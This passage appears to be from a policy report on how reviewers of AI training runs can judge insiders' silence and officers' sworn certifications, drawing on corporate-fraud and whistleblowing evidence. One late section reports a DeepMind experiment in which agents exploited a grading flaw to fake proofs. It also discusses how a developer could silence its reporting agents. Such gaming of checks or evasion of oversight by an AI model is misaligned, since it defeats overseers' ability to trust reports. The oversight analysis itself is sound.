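In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) used shareholder lawsuits to identify 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, leaving out suits that courts dismissed or companies settled for small sums. They then searched the news coverage, about 800 articles per case, to find who or what first brought each fraud to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

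Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed more than any one group whose job was to catch fraud, but they also had far better information. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If so, in about five cases out of six the employees who knew left it to somebody else to expose the fraud. The true share exposed by employees may be somewhat higher, because an employee who secretly tipped off a journalist would not be counted.

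Here too, employees suffered for speaking up, and 82% of those who gave their names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

The most useful finding is that employees exposed a larger share of frauds where they had a better chance of a financial reward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15–30% of whatever the government recovers. Healthcare employees have a better chance of such a reward because the government pays for much of American healthcare. They exposed 41% of the frauds in their industry, compared with 14% for employees in other industries. The difference persisted after accounting for how heavily an industry was regulated and how hierarchical its companies were. Healthcare also had a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits, which counts against the worry that rewards mainly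 attract false accusations. However, the whole sample contained only 27 employee whistleblowers, and those who won under the Act received an average of $46.7 million.

Legal protection had no such visible effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. This does not prove that fewer employees spoke, because the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, which reduced the share left for other groups. The study also covers only about two years after the Act. Still, these figures don't support expecting better whistleblower protection to produce a wave of reports. Dyck and colleagues suggest that job protection does little about ostracism or a stalled career, and is worthless if the company goes bankrupt.

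### Frauds that nobody exposes

All 216 of those frauds came to light. To estimate how many frauds never do, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the books carefully. Journalists and investors were also searching these companies for the next scandal.

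Suppose that intense scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed fraud at three in every 100, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at only one in every 100 other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of frauds. The true share could be lower, because even the intense scrutiny would have missed some.

The real figures also gave a best estimate of about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The method depends on Andersen's clients being no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier research had found their accounts to be about as reliable as those of other companies, despite Andersen's reputation. "Fraud" here includes alleged fraud, since companies almost always settle such cases before a verdict.

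Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate that employees expose six of every 100 frauds. About 33 of every 100 come to light, and six is the result if employees expose 17% of those. The estimate is rough because the studies used different samples and the 17% excludes frauds that companies revealed themselves.

Six in 100 is a rate per fraud, and the rate per witness must be lower. If ten employees knew of each fraud and decided independently whether to expose it, each would have had about a 0.6% chance of doing so. That is close to the 1% used earlier to show why the number of witnesses matters, although both the ten and the 1% are guesses. The chance that the reviewer hears from somebody could be higher than these figures suggest, because an employee can report a departure from the plan without being the first to expose it.

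### Reports that stay inside the company

Many employees report concerns inside their companies that never become public. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. The data came from the largest provider of the reporting channels that Sarbanes-Oxley requires for accounting concerns.

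Employees use the channels, but seldom for the purpose Congress intended. More than half of the reports were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, or fewer than 14 per company over the whole period. That share fell after 2010, when a new law offered rewards to people who took such concerns to the authorities. A channel at an AI company might likewise receive mostly complaints about managers, and only occasionally a report about a training run.

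Companies that received more internal reports went on to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that when a company's use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 9.1% less in settlements. Managers may have used the reports to fix problems before they grew, but a company whose staff trust the hotline may also be better run. The researchers, Stubben and Welch, could not read the reports to see what managers had done about them.

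When insiders first report a concern internally, an outside reviewer can learn of it later. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) cites an SEC finding that about 75% of the whistleblowers the agency rewarded in 2021 had first raised their concerns inside the company. A post-training engineer worried about the second stage of reinforcement learning would probably ask a manager about it. If the manager reassured the engineer, the reviewer might never hear of the concern.

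### What the SEC's rewards achieve

The SEC pays people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In fiscal year 2025, it received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people, and awarded more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Awards had totaled $600 million in 2023 and $255 million in 2024 (Sadoudi, *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, 2026). The total rose again in the year to September 2026, when the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026).

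These numbers show that rewards bring in some valuable information along with much that leads nowhere. They do not show what share of people who know about a securities fraud come forward, since the SEC cannot count those who stay silent. Dividing the 48 awards by the 27,000 tips would not give a success rate either, because a case may take years to produce a penalty.

Someone has to sort the tips, and Beri and Baker report complaints that the SEC programme has only 30 to 50 staff for tens of thousands of tips a year. A reviewer overseeing a handful of AI developers would receive far fewer, though one persistent correspondent could still take up a lot of time.

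The SEC can also reduce an award if the whistleblower waited unreasonably long to report, and it did so eight times in fiscal 2025. An AI reviewer could copy this rule for training runs, with the full reward for reports that arrive before the model's release and a smaller one for later reports.

Financial rewards for insiders would be harder to copy. A reward set as a percentage of a penalty is large only if the penalty is large, and 30% of SB 53's $1 million maximum is $300,000. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk when he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement at OpenAI.

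Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers should receive a larger percentage of the penalty than the SEC pays, unless penalties are high enough for the SEC's percentage to make up for the careers whistleblowers would give up. The reward must stay smaller than the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, report it, and share the profit.

### Fifteen years of silence at Biopreparat

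Even a very large workforce can keep a secret for a long time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts that the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, just as it was beginning a massive expansion of its own programme. Two years later the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people.

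*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Western governments had suspicions about the programme but did not learn its full scale until senior scientists defected. Vladimir Pasechnik asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in 1989 and described a programme about ten times larger than the West had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, one of its most senior scientists, defected in 1992 and confirmed this. The British kept Pasechnik's account to themselves, and the public did not hear it until 1994.

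If even 1,000 of Biopreparat's employees had understood what it was for, and each had a 1% chance of telling the West over those fifteen years, the chance that none of them would tell was about one in 23,000. For a 50% chance of silence, each person's chance of telling would have had to be about 0.07%. So either very few employees knew enough to expose the programme, or those who did were extremely unlikely to talk. Probably both were true, since the work was secret and Soviet citizens could not easily leave the country.

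Biopreparat is an extreme case, and it is well known partly because the silence lasted so long. An engineer in San Francisco who wants to report a departure from the approved plan does not need to defect, and can probably find another job within weeks. But the case undermines the idea that a secret must leak once enough people are working on it. Whether it leaks depends on how many of them understand what they are seeing and can safely reach someone who will listen. Pasechnik was a senior scientist, and he spoke only once he was abroad.

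### What AI insiders have disclosed

Staff at AI companies have spoken out repeatedly since 2024, often at some personal sacrifice. Whether that should reassure the reviewer depends on what the staff disclosed.

Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI was about his freedom to criticise the company after leaving it. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down when the press reported on its terms. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked for the freedom to warn the public, but did not accuse a company of training a particular model improperly.

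In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and not because of her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this, and that other employees will draw their own conclusions. She objected to a product the company was planning to launch, whereas a reviewer of training runs would need to hear about changes the company had not declared.

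The AI Whistleblower Initiative summarises two other insiders' accounts, both from 2025, of what their companies are like to work for. Tijmen Blankevoort, who was leaving Meta, described staff who feared performance reviews and dismissal. Calvin French-Owen gave a mostly favourable picture of OpenAI, where he had asked about the quarterly roadmap and learned that there was none. Before OpenAI launched its coding product, Codex, several teams had independently built three or four prototypes. Engineers who work this way may not think of an extra training stage as a departure, because changing course is part of their job.

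General warnings are of limited use in judging a particular run. If a respected researcher resigns and calls a company reckless, the reviewer might reasonably raise the initial probability of a departure from the plan and ask for more checks, but wouldn't know from the warning which run to look at or which records to request. A specific claim such as "The company released a different copy of the model from the one we tested in March" is much less dramatic, but the reviewer could start investigating it the same day.

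An allegation about Huawei in 2025 came closer to this. An anonymous author on the code-sharing site GitHub, who claimed to work for the company, wrote that one of its teams had built some of Huawei's Pangu models from other companies' weights instead of training them from scratch. The team had allegedly used the weights of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and later those of DeepSeek-V3, and presented the results as its own work. The author also wrote that, according to colleagues, the team deliberately trained on poor-quality data to remove traces of Qwen.

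The account named a team, the models the team had allegedly copied and a method of concealment, so outsiders had something to check. A research group called HonestAGI had compared one of the Pangu models with a Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.927 between their parameters; similar models usually do not exceed 0.7. This result supports part of the allegation but does not show who copied the weights or whether anyone tried to hide it. Huawei acknowledged only that it had referred to open-source code, which it called common practice. The author's identity remained unconfirmed, and the claim about removing traces was second-hand.

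The Huawei author was not reporting a breach of an approved plan. No law yet requires such plans, so the lack of reports about them is not evidence that employees would stay silent if a law did require them.

The author's apparent grievance may also be useful to a reviewer. Another team at Huawei had struggled to train large models from scratch on the company's own chips, and the author complained of a double standard in how the company allocated computing power and other resources. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least a third of their cases. At the fictional company, the reviewer might learn of the compute overrun from a team that had waited two months for chips the plan said would be available.

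## What a reviewer can infer when nobody reports

Most training runs will probably end without anyone reporting a departure from the plan. The reviewer then has to judge whether the run followed the plan or the people who knew of a departure kept quiet. Once the reviewer has guessed how many people would have known of a departure and how likely each was to report it, they can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly the lack of reports suggests that the run followed the plan.

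### Counting the silent runs

Imagine 1,000 finished runs, of which 100 departed from their plans. Before learning whether anyone reported a departure, the reviewer should give each run a 10% chance of being one. Suppose ten people knew of each departure, each had a 5% chance of reporting it, and they decided independently. Each person then has a 95% chance of staying silent, and the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About 60 of the 100 departures therefore go unreported.

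If nobody reports a departure that didn't happen, the 900 conforming runs also have no reports. The reviewer then has 960 runs without a report and cannot tell which 60 departed from their plans. The absence of a report therefore lowers the probability that a given run departed only modestly, from 10% to about 6.2%.

If there are 100 witnesses and each independently has a 95% chance of staying silent about a departure, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, fewer than one of the 100 departures goes unreported, and the probability that a run with no reports departed from its plan falls to about 0.07%.

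In general, if *p* is the probability of a departure beforehand, *n* the number of people who know of it and *q* the chance that each reports it, then

probability of a departure, given silence = *p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)]

The 10%, the 5% and the other inputs in this section are illustrative. The 5% may be too low. If employees exposed departures from the plan at the rate estimated earlier for corporate fraud, roughly six in 100, silence would lower a 10% probability only to about 9.5%.

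The value of *q* also depends on when the reviewer has to decide, because only reports that have arrived by then count. Whistleblowers often take months to speak, and a company may want to release its model within weeks of finishing it. If only a third of the eventual reports would have arrived by the decision date, a *q* of 5% becomes about 1.7%, and the silence of 100 witnesses lowers the probability to about 2% instead of 0.07%. A reviewer who approves a release because nobody has reported should therefore review the question again a year later.

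### A cause that silences everyone

The figure of 0.07% depends on 100 people deciding independently whether to report. People who work together share managers, contracts, friends and beliefs, so a single cause might keep them all quiet. They might have watched a colleague lose a job for complaining, or feel loyal to a company they think is safer than its rivals. They might believe that the reviewer had permitted the change.

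Suppose there is a 30% chance that some such cause silences everyone who knows of a departure, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. Call this chance *s*. The probability of silence after a departure is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

For ten witnesses this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.60, or about 72%. For 100 it is just over 30%. The table gives the reviewer's probability of a departure when nobody reports, assuming a prior probability of 10% and *q* of 5%.

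| People who know | Independent decisions | 30% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 3.2% |

The shared cause makes little difference with three witnesses, because their silence was weak evidence anyway. With 100 witnesses, it makes the remaining probability about fifty times larger.

The last column stops falling at about 3.2% because extra witnesses help only when they decide independently whether to report. They shrink the second term of the formula towards zero but don't change the first term, *s*. If fear keeps employees silent in 30 of every 100 departures from the plan, those 30 look the same to the reviewer whether each company has a hundred employees or a thousand. To get below 3.2%, the reviewer has to make the shared cause of silence less likely.

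This may also explain the long silence at Biopreparat. The one in 23,000 chance calculated earlier assumed that its employees decided independently whether to report, but the state controlled their jobs and the country's borders, which gave them a very strong shared reason to stay silent.

The reviewer can look for signs that the silence has a shared cause. If employees regularly use the channel for small matters, such as a wrong date in a declaration, they evidently know it exists and are not too afraid to use it. If the channel has never received a report, employees may have had nothing to report, or they may have been afraid to. But small complaints do not rule out a shared belief that a change was allowed, because employees who believed this would report other problems but not the change.

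### When witnesses wait for one another

Witnesses can also influence one another without a common cause. In a large group, each may assume that somebody else will speak. Suppose that *q*, each witness's chance of reporting, is 5% in a group of ten but only 0.5% in a group of 100. Silence from all 100 then lowers the reviewer's probability to 6.3%, almost the same as silence from all ten.

People may also hold back because they fear being the only one to speak. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person in power who may abuse several others, each of whom decides whether to report it. When the punishment is large relative to the abuser's gain, each victim is more willing to report if others are likely to report too, but the abuser has less reason to harm a second person after harming one. A genuine victim therefore has reason to expect to be the only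 one reporting. In the model, these pressures can make reports almost worthless as evidence and abuse very likely.

The model only partly fits a training run. The victims in the model suffer separate abuses, whereas the engineers at the fictional company would all have seen the same overrun, so each could expect the others to confirm the story. The model applies better to the second reinforcement learning stage, where an evaluator and a post-training engineer each know half of what happened and may not know about each other. One of Pei and Strulovici's remedies is to reduce the punishment, contrary to the instinct to increase penalties when a reporting system is weak.

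### What silence says about each departure

The three fictional departures differ in how many people would know of them and in how likely it is that all of those people would stay silent.

In the compute overrun example, perhaps 100 people would notice that the run went on too long, but only five might know that the plan set a limit. With only a hotline, *n* is five. If staff can also check the company's declaration, *n* rises to 100.

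Thirty people might know about the extra stage of reinforcement learning, but most of them would think it was routine, so the chance that they all stay silent could be 80%. Adding more post-training engineers would hardly help, because they would think the same. If staff check a complete list of stages instead, it no longer matters whether they think the stage was routine, and the chance that they all stay silent might fall to 30%.

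For the virology papers, suppose that half of all such departures are accidents that nobody notices, and that three people know about each of the rest. For the accidents, *n* is zero, so it is certain that nobody will report them.

The table starts each departure at 10% and keeps *q* at 5%.

| Departure | Silence with only a hotline | Silence when staff check declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Compute overrun | 8.6% (5 witnesses, *s* = 30%) | 3.3% (100 witnesses, *s* = 30%) |
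| Extra stage | 8.6% (30 witnesses, *s* = 80%) | 4.8% (30 witnesses, *s* = 30%) |
| Virology papers | 9.5% (3 witnesses or none, *s* = 30%) | 9.5% (no change) |

With only a hotline, the reviewer can infer very little from silence about any of the departures. The declarations make silence two or three times as reassuring about the first two departures, because they bring in witnesses who have not read the plan and remove a belief that would have kept others quiet. Many of the people who stay silent here are not the loyal accomplices Baker and colleagues worried about, and the reviewer can learn what they know by asking a better question.

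Silence also changes where the reviewer should look next. The three departures were equally likely at first, but after a period with declarations and no reports, the virology papers account for more than half of the remaining risk. A reviewer with time for only one technical check should therefore check the training data.

### Why a small group is easier to intimidate

So far *q* has been the same for everyone, but it is probably lower in a small group, because the company can more easily work out who spoke. If 100 people knew about the overrun, a manager looking for the source would have 100 suspects, whereas if only three knew about the virology papers, each could expect to be suspected at once. Departures like the one involving the virology papers therefore have fewer witnesses, and each witness has more reason to fear reporting.

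A confidential channel does not solve this, because the company can see what the reviewer does next. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models the problem as a game between someone who may misbehave, a monitor who sees it, and a principal who can intervene but cannot verify what the monitor says. The wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes whenever the monitor complains, an intervention reveals that the monitor has complained. The wrongdoer can then tie retaliation to complaints, and a principal who responds too readily soon stops receiving them.

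Suppose the reviewer audits the fictional company only after someone makes a report, and the chief technology officer tells the data team that an audit would end their careers. A data engineer who reports the papers is then certain to bring on both the audit and the punishment, while one who stays silent is safe. If the threat keeps everyone silent, the company never has to carry it out.

Now suppose the reviewer audits 30% of runs when nobody has complained and 70% when somebody has. A report then raises the engineer's risk by 40 percentage points instead of 100. To keep its threat, the company would have to punish people after audits that none of them caused, and so lose loyal staff. The engineer can also explain the audit innocently, since some audits happen without a complaint.

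The drawback is that the reviewer ignores 30% of the complaints and spends time on audits that nobody asked for. But the reviewer who always responded could infer almost nothing from silence, because staff would stay silent both at a company that kept to its plan and at one that had intimidated them.

### How much deniability costs

Richter and Kusner (2026) measure this trade-off in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*. In their model, an auditor oversees several targets, which could be companies, teams or product lines. At each step, the auditor collects confidential reports and chooses one target to audit. The targets see the whole sequence of audits. As a worst case, Richter and Kusner assume that the company under suspicion knows exactly how the auditor makes its choices, and everything else that matters except whether one particular report exists.

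They then compare two worlds that are identical apart from that report. The employee is protected if the audits look much the same in both. Formally, for every possible set *A* of audit sequences,

chance of a sequence in *A* with the report ≤ chance of a sequence in *A* without it + δ

and the same holds with the two worlds exchanged. This is a form of *differential privacy*, a standard way to limit what published results reveal about any one contribution to them. A smaller δ means better protection. However the company analyses the audits, its chance of correctly detecting a report can exceed its chance of a false alarm by at most δ.

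With δ at 0.1, if a company initially thought there was a 50% chance that someone had reported, the audits could raise its chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 55%. If it initially put the chance at 20%, it could already be right 80% of the time by assuming that nobody had reported, and the audits could raise that to at most 82%.

The obvious way to provide this protection is *randomised response*, a technique from survey research that Chassang and Padró i Miquel adapted for whistleblowing. In Richter and Kusner's version, the auditor sometimes picks a target at random and otherwise picks the one with the most reports. They prove that the probability of choosing the most-reported target exceeds pure chance by at most δ.

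Suppose there are five targets and δ is 0.1. An auditor who ignored every report would choose the most-reported target 20% of the time. With randomised response, the auditor chooses it at most 30% of the time, because at least seven in eight choices must be random. That limit is the same whether the target has one report against it or forty, so the method wastes evidence when it is strongest.

In Richter and Kusner's alternative, the auditor keeps a running total of reports about each target, adds random noise to each total, audits the target with the highest noisy total and then restarts that target's count. The noise hides a few reports but not a large number. For a single decision with δ at 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about four reports. If one of the five targets leads the others by ten reports, their formula implies that the auditor chooses it at least 85% of the time.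 A longer series of audits requires more noise, but the amount grows very slowly. In their simulations, the method performed almost as well as auditing without privacy, while randomised response barely reacted to a growing lead.

The method suits the compute overrun, which many people could report. It is much less useful for the virology papers, and no better algorithm could fix this, because the limit follows from the definition of privacy. The definition covers the set of all audit sequences in which the auditor visits this company, so a single report can raise the chance of a visit by at most δ. If δ is 0.1 and only one engineer reports the papers, the chance of an audit rises by at most ten percentage points. Raising δ to 0.5 would let the reviewer respond more strongly, but the company in the even-odds example could then guess correctly up to 75% of the time.

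A reviewer who oversees only a handful of frontier developers can take the simpler option of auditing every run, so that the choice of target reveals nothing. The auditors would also have to ask every team for the same kinds of records, since Richter and Kusner warn that an audit with too narrow a scope can expose the reporter. If inspectors ask only for the virology filter's logs, the three people who knew about the filter will come under suspicion, however the auditor chose which run to audit.

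Their guarantee also weakens with each report from the same person, so an engineer who writes three times has a δ of 0.3 instead of 0.1. It assumes that the auditor keeps the reports secret, and it gives no protection if the company's access logs show who opened the relevant files. Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits. Even so, a scheme that made employees feel safer would make their silence more informative. If *q* doubled to 10%, the silence of three independent witnesses would lower a 10% probability to 7.5% instead of 8.7%.

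### Whether automation removes the witnesses

AI companies are handing more of their engineering to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If an agent makes a change that a team of engineers would once have made, fewer people may know about it.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that automation had not significantly accelerated AI research as a whole and that people remained involved even where it had taken over parts of the work. Seven weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He gave automation more weight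 than the October report did, but he was describing systems that assist scientists, so people could still have seen most of the work.

The 88% is less reassuring than it looks, because it counts changes that involved at least one person, while the reviewer's calculation depends on how many people each change involved. One engineer who directs twenty agents counts as human involvement in all their work but is only one witness to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. If automation reduced the number of people who knew of the extra reinforcement learning stage from thirty to six, their silence after checking the declarations would lower the reviewer's probability only to 8.3%, rather than to 4.8%.

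Automation may also remove the most useful witnesses first. The engineers who monitor a training run are well placed to contradict a false end date, but they may not be needed if an AI agent does the monitoring. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area.

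The people who remain are likely to be more senior. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The people who make those decisions are also the ones who would have ordered a deliberate departure from the approved plan. So a company could keep humans in charge of every important decision and still lose most of the employees who might have objected to one.

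Automation has not gone far enough to make insiders useless. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so people still lead most of it. But a rule might take years to pass, and automation could go further in that time. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A reviewer should therefore ask how many people worked on each stage of every run, rather than reuse an estimate from the last one.

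### Agents that report on the run

If agents replace the witnesses, perhaps they could also replace the whistleblowers. A developer could give every agent that works on a run a copy of the approved plan and a way to alert the reviewer. This would solve the problem that few human insiders have read the plan, and agents also have no careers to lose by reporting.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment at Google DeepMind, which Constantin (2026) describes in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. Researchers gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and the trick spread through the group within 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

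Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026) adds that the agents had solved the first 37 problems properly in under an hour. They then "solved" the other 34 by redefining the terms in the problems, often in a single line of code. Some of the agents that noticed used a tool meant for bug reports to alert the human supervisors. The same outlet's *DeepMind teste 100 agents IA dans une simulation* (2026) reports that others organised protests and called for a boycott of the false proofs, but that these efforts failed because the agents could not enforce the rules.

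A reporting rate of one in four is far above the 5% assumed for employees. With 100 independent witnesses at that rate, silence would practically rule out a departure from the plan. But the agents in the experiment knew the rule and could see the cheating, while an agent that schedules jobs on a cluster might see only that another job has arrived. The experiment also had no employer with a reason to keep the agents quiet.

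All 100 agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their behaviour still varied, so copies of a model can provide partly independent evidence. The bigger difficulty is that a developer that trains its own agents, writes their instructions and controls their connection to the outside could silence all of them with one change, far more easily than it could silence a hundred engineers. If the reviewer thinks there is an even chance that the company has done this, the silence of any number of agents cannot lower a 10% probability that the run departed from its plan below about 5.3%.

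The reviewer could reduce that chance by choosing a model from another developer, writing its instructions and giving it direct access to the run's logs. The reviewer could also occasionally plant a harmless discrepancy to test whether the agents report it. The company would still decide which logs the agents saw, unless the reviewer could independently check that the logs were complete.

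## Whether a signature under penalty is informative

A lack of reports may mean only that nobody dared to report. Certification avoids this problem because an officer must either sign or refuse. But the reviewer learns little from a signature if the officer would also have signed had the run departed from the plan. Whether the officer would have signed anyway depends on what they knew and what they stood to gain or lose.

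### When a false signature pays

For a company that cares only about money, a false signature pays when

gain from the false signature > chance of exposure × penalty

Suppose a false certificate counted as a violation of SB 53, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million. If the chance of exposure were 10%, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000.

The gain could be far larger. If the fictional company found the virology papers in its data after training, it might need another 100 days to train the model again without them. If signing falsely would save it $50 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if exposure were certain. At a 10% chance of exposure, the fine would have to exceed $500 million. Exposure would also bring lawsuits, lost customers and a hostile reviewer, which probably matter more to a large developer than the fine.

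Personal criminal liability changes the incentive to lie, because the officer doesn't receive the company's $50 million but would personally serve any prison sentence. Perjury in California carries a sentence of up to four years. Suppose the chief technology officer would earn a $500,000 bonus for releasing the model on time, and thinks a conviction would be as bad as losing $20 million. If every exposed lie led to a conviction, a 10% chance of exposure would give lying an expected cost of $2 million, four times the bonus.

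However, a prosecutor has to prove that the officer knew the certificate was false. If only one exposure in five ends in a conviction, the expected cost falls to $400,000 and lying pays again. With these invented figures, the threat of prison deters lying only if more than a quarter of exposures lead to convictions. An officer who owns a large stake in the company might have much more than a bonus to gain. But exposure can end a career without a conviction, and many people would not lie under oath for any amount of money.

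### Lying and not knowing

An officer who doesn't know that a training run departed from its approved plan signs a false certification in good faith, so a penalty for knowing falsehood doesn't apply to them. A heavier penalty can reduce such errors only if it makes officers investigate more thoroughly before they sign.

Both failures limit what the reviewer can infer from a signature. Suppose again that the reviewer starts with a 20% probability of a departure and that officers always sign when the run followed the plan. The table gives the probability of a departure after the officer signs.

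| | Officers who know of a departure never sign | Half of the officers who know sign anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Officers know of half of departures | 11% | 16% |
| Officers know of 80% of departures | 5% | 13% |

A signature is strong evidence only when officers both investigate and tell the truth. If half of the informed officers are willing to lie, better investigation lowers the probability that a signed-off run departed from its plan only from 16% to 13%. If officers know of only half of departures, a penalty that stops all lying lowers it only to 11%.

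### The sworn statements of 2002

The SEC came close to testing certification in isolation in 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law. Its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* applied to 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. The chief executive and chief financial officer of each had to swear that its latest reports were accurate, or explain under oath why such a statement would be incorrect. The SEC published the statements and estimated that each company would need about 25 hours to provide the information.

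About 700 of the companies had to file by 14 August. A week before the deadline, only 87 had done so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*. Most of the rest filed in time. Hirtle (2003) points out in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* that the companies that did not certify were bankrupt or had well-publicised accounting problems. Investors therefore already had reason to doubt them.

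If investors learned something from a signature, the company's share price should have moved when its officers signed. Researchers tested this with *event studies*, which measure a share's *abnormal return*, the difference between its actual return on a given day and the return predicted from its usual relationship to the market.

*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2002) studied 688 of the companies and called certification a "non-event". It found no significant abnormal returns, whether or not a company's officers had certified, and concluded that investors could already tell which companies had transparent accounts.

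Griffin and Lont (2003) disagree with Bhattacharya and colleagues in *Taking the Oath*. They object that most companies that missed the deadline were just late, so comparing them with companies that met it would reveal little, and that Bhattacharya and colleagues did not allow for earnings announcements that fell on the same days. Average returns can also hide a reaction if some prices rise and others fall, so Griffin and Lont measured the size of each movement regardless of direction and compared it with movements around the same companies' filings in earlier years. Prices moved unusually far when the SEC issued its order, when Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, and when companies filed their first certificates.

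A large price movement doesn't show that investors found the signatures reassuring. In a letter to the SEC, Griffin suggested that investors were uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost. If so, prices moved because of the new rule, and investors may have learned nothing about whether a company's accounts were true.

Two other studies found that certification raised share prices. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (*The Accounting Review*, 2006) reports positive abnormal returns on average for companies whose officers swore to their accounts. This fits the paper's hypothesis that sworn certification makes a company's disclosures more credible to investors.

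Hirtle looked only at 40 large bank holding companies, all of which certified. Their shares rose an average of 0.2–0.3% more than expected on the day they certified, which was not statistically significant. But on 31 July, when the first two banks certified, their shares gained more than 2%, and the shares of banks that had yet to certify rose too. Hirtle's explanation is that investors had worried about banks in general and took the first signatures as a sign that the others would follow. When she added each bank's return on 31 July to its return on its own certification day, the total gain averaged 0.85–1%.

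Hirtle turned to this explanation after the simpler test had found little, which is a reason for caution. The date is also a problem, because President Bush had signed Sarbanes-Oxley the day before. But Hirtle also checked the next 25 largest bank holding companies, which the SEC's order did not cover, and found no significant gain on the same days. If the new law or general good news about banks had caused the rise, those banks' shares should have risen too.

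### Why the market studies differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Bhattacharya and colleagues looked for an average rise or fall across all kinds of companies, whereas Griffin and Lont looked for movement in either direction. Hirtle studied banks, whose accounts are hard for outsiders to judge because loans are difficult to value and banks can change their investments quickly. The gains in her sample were larger for banks with more of these features. Her results suggest that a signature matters most when investors have little other information.

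The reviewer of a training run is in a similar position to those investors. Nobody outside the fictional company publishes figures on how it trained its model, so an officer's signature could add more information than it would for a well-understood retailer.

Share prices are still an imperfect test because they react to surprises. If nearly everyone expects an officer to sign, the signature causes little movement even when the officer checked the accounts carefully. The prospect of certifying may also deter an executive from falsifying the accounts, and an event study of the day of signing would miss this benefit.

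Event studies also measure whether investors believed the signatures, not whether that belief was justified. Griffin and Lont observe that the first certificates did not lead many companies to correct their accounts, perhaps because most of the accounts were sound. But Dyck and colleagues estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, so some officers may have signed without finding the problems, or despite knowing about them.

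### What changed after Sarbanes-Oxley

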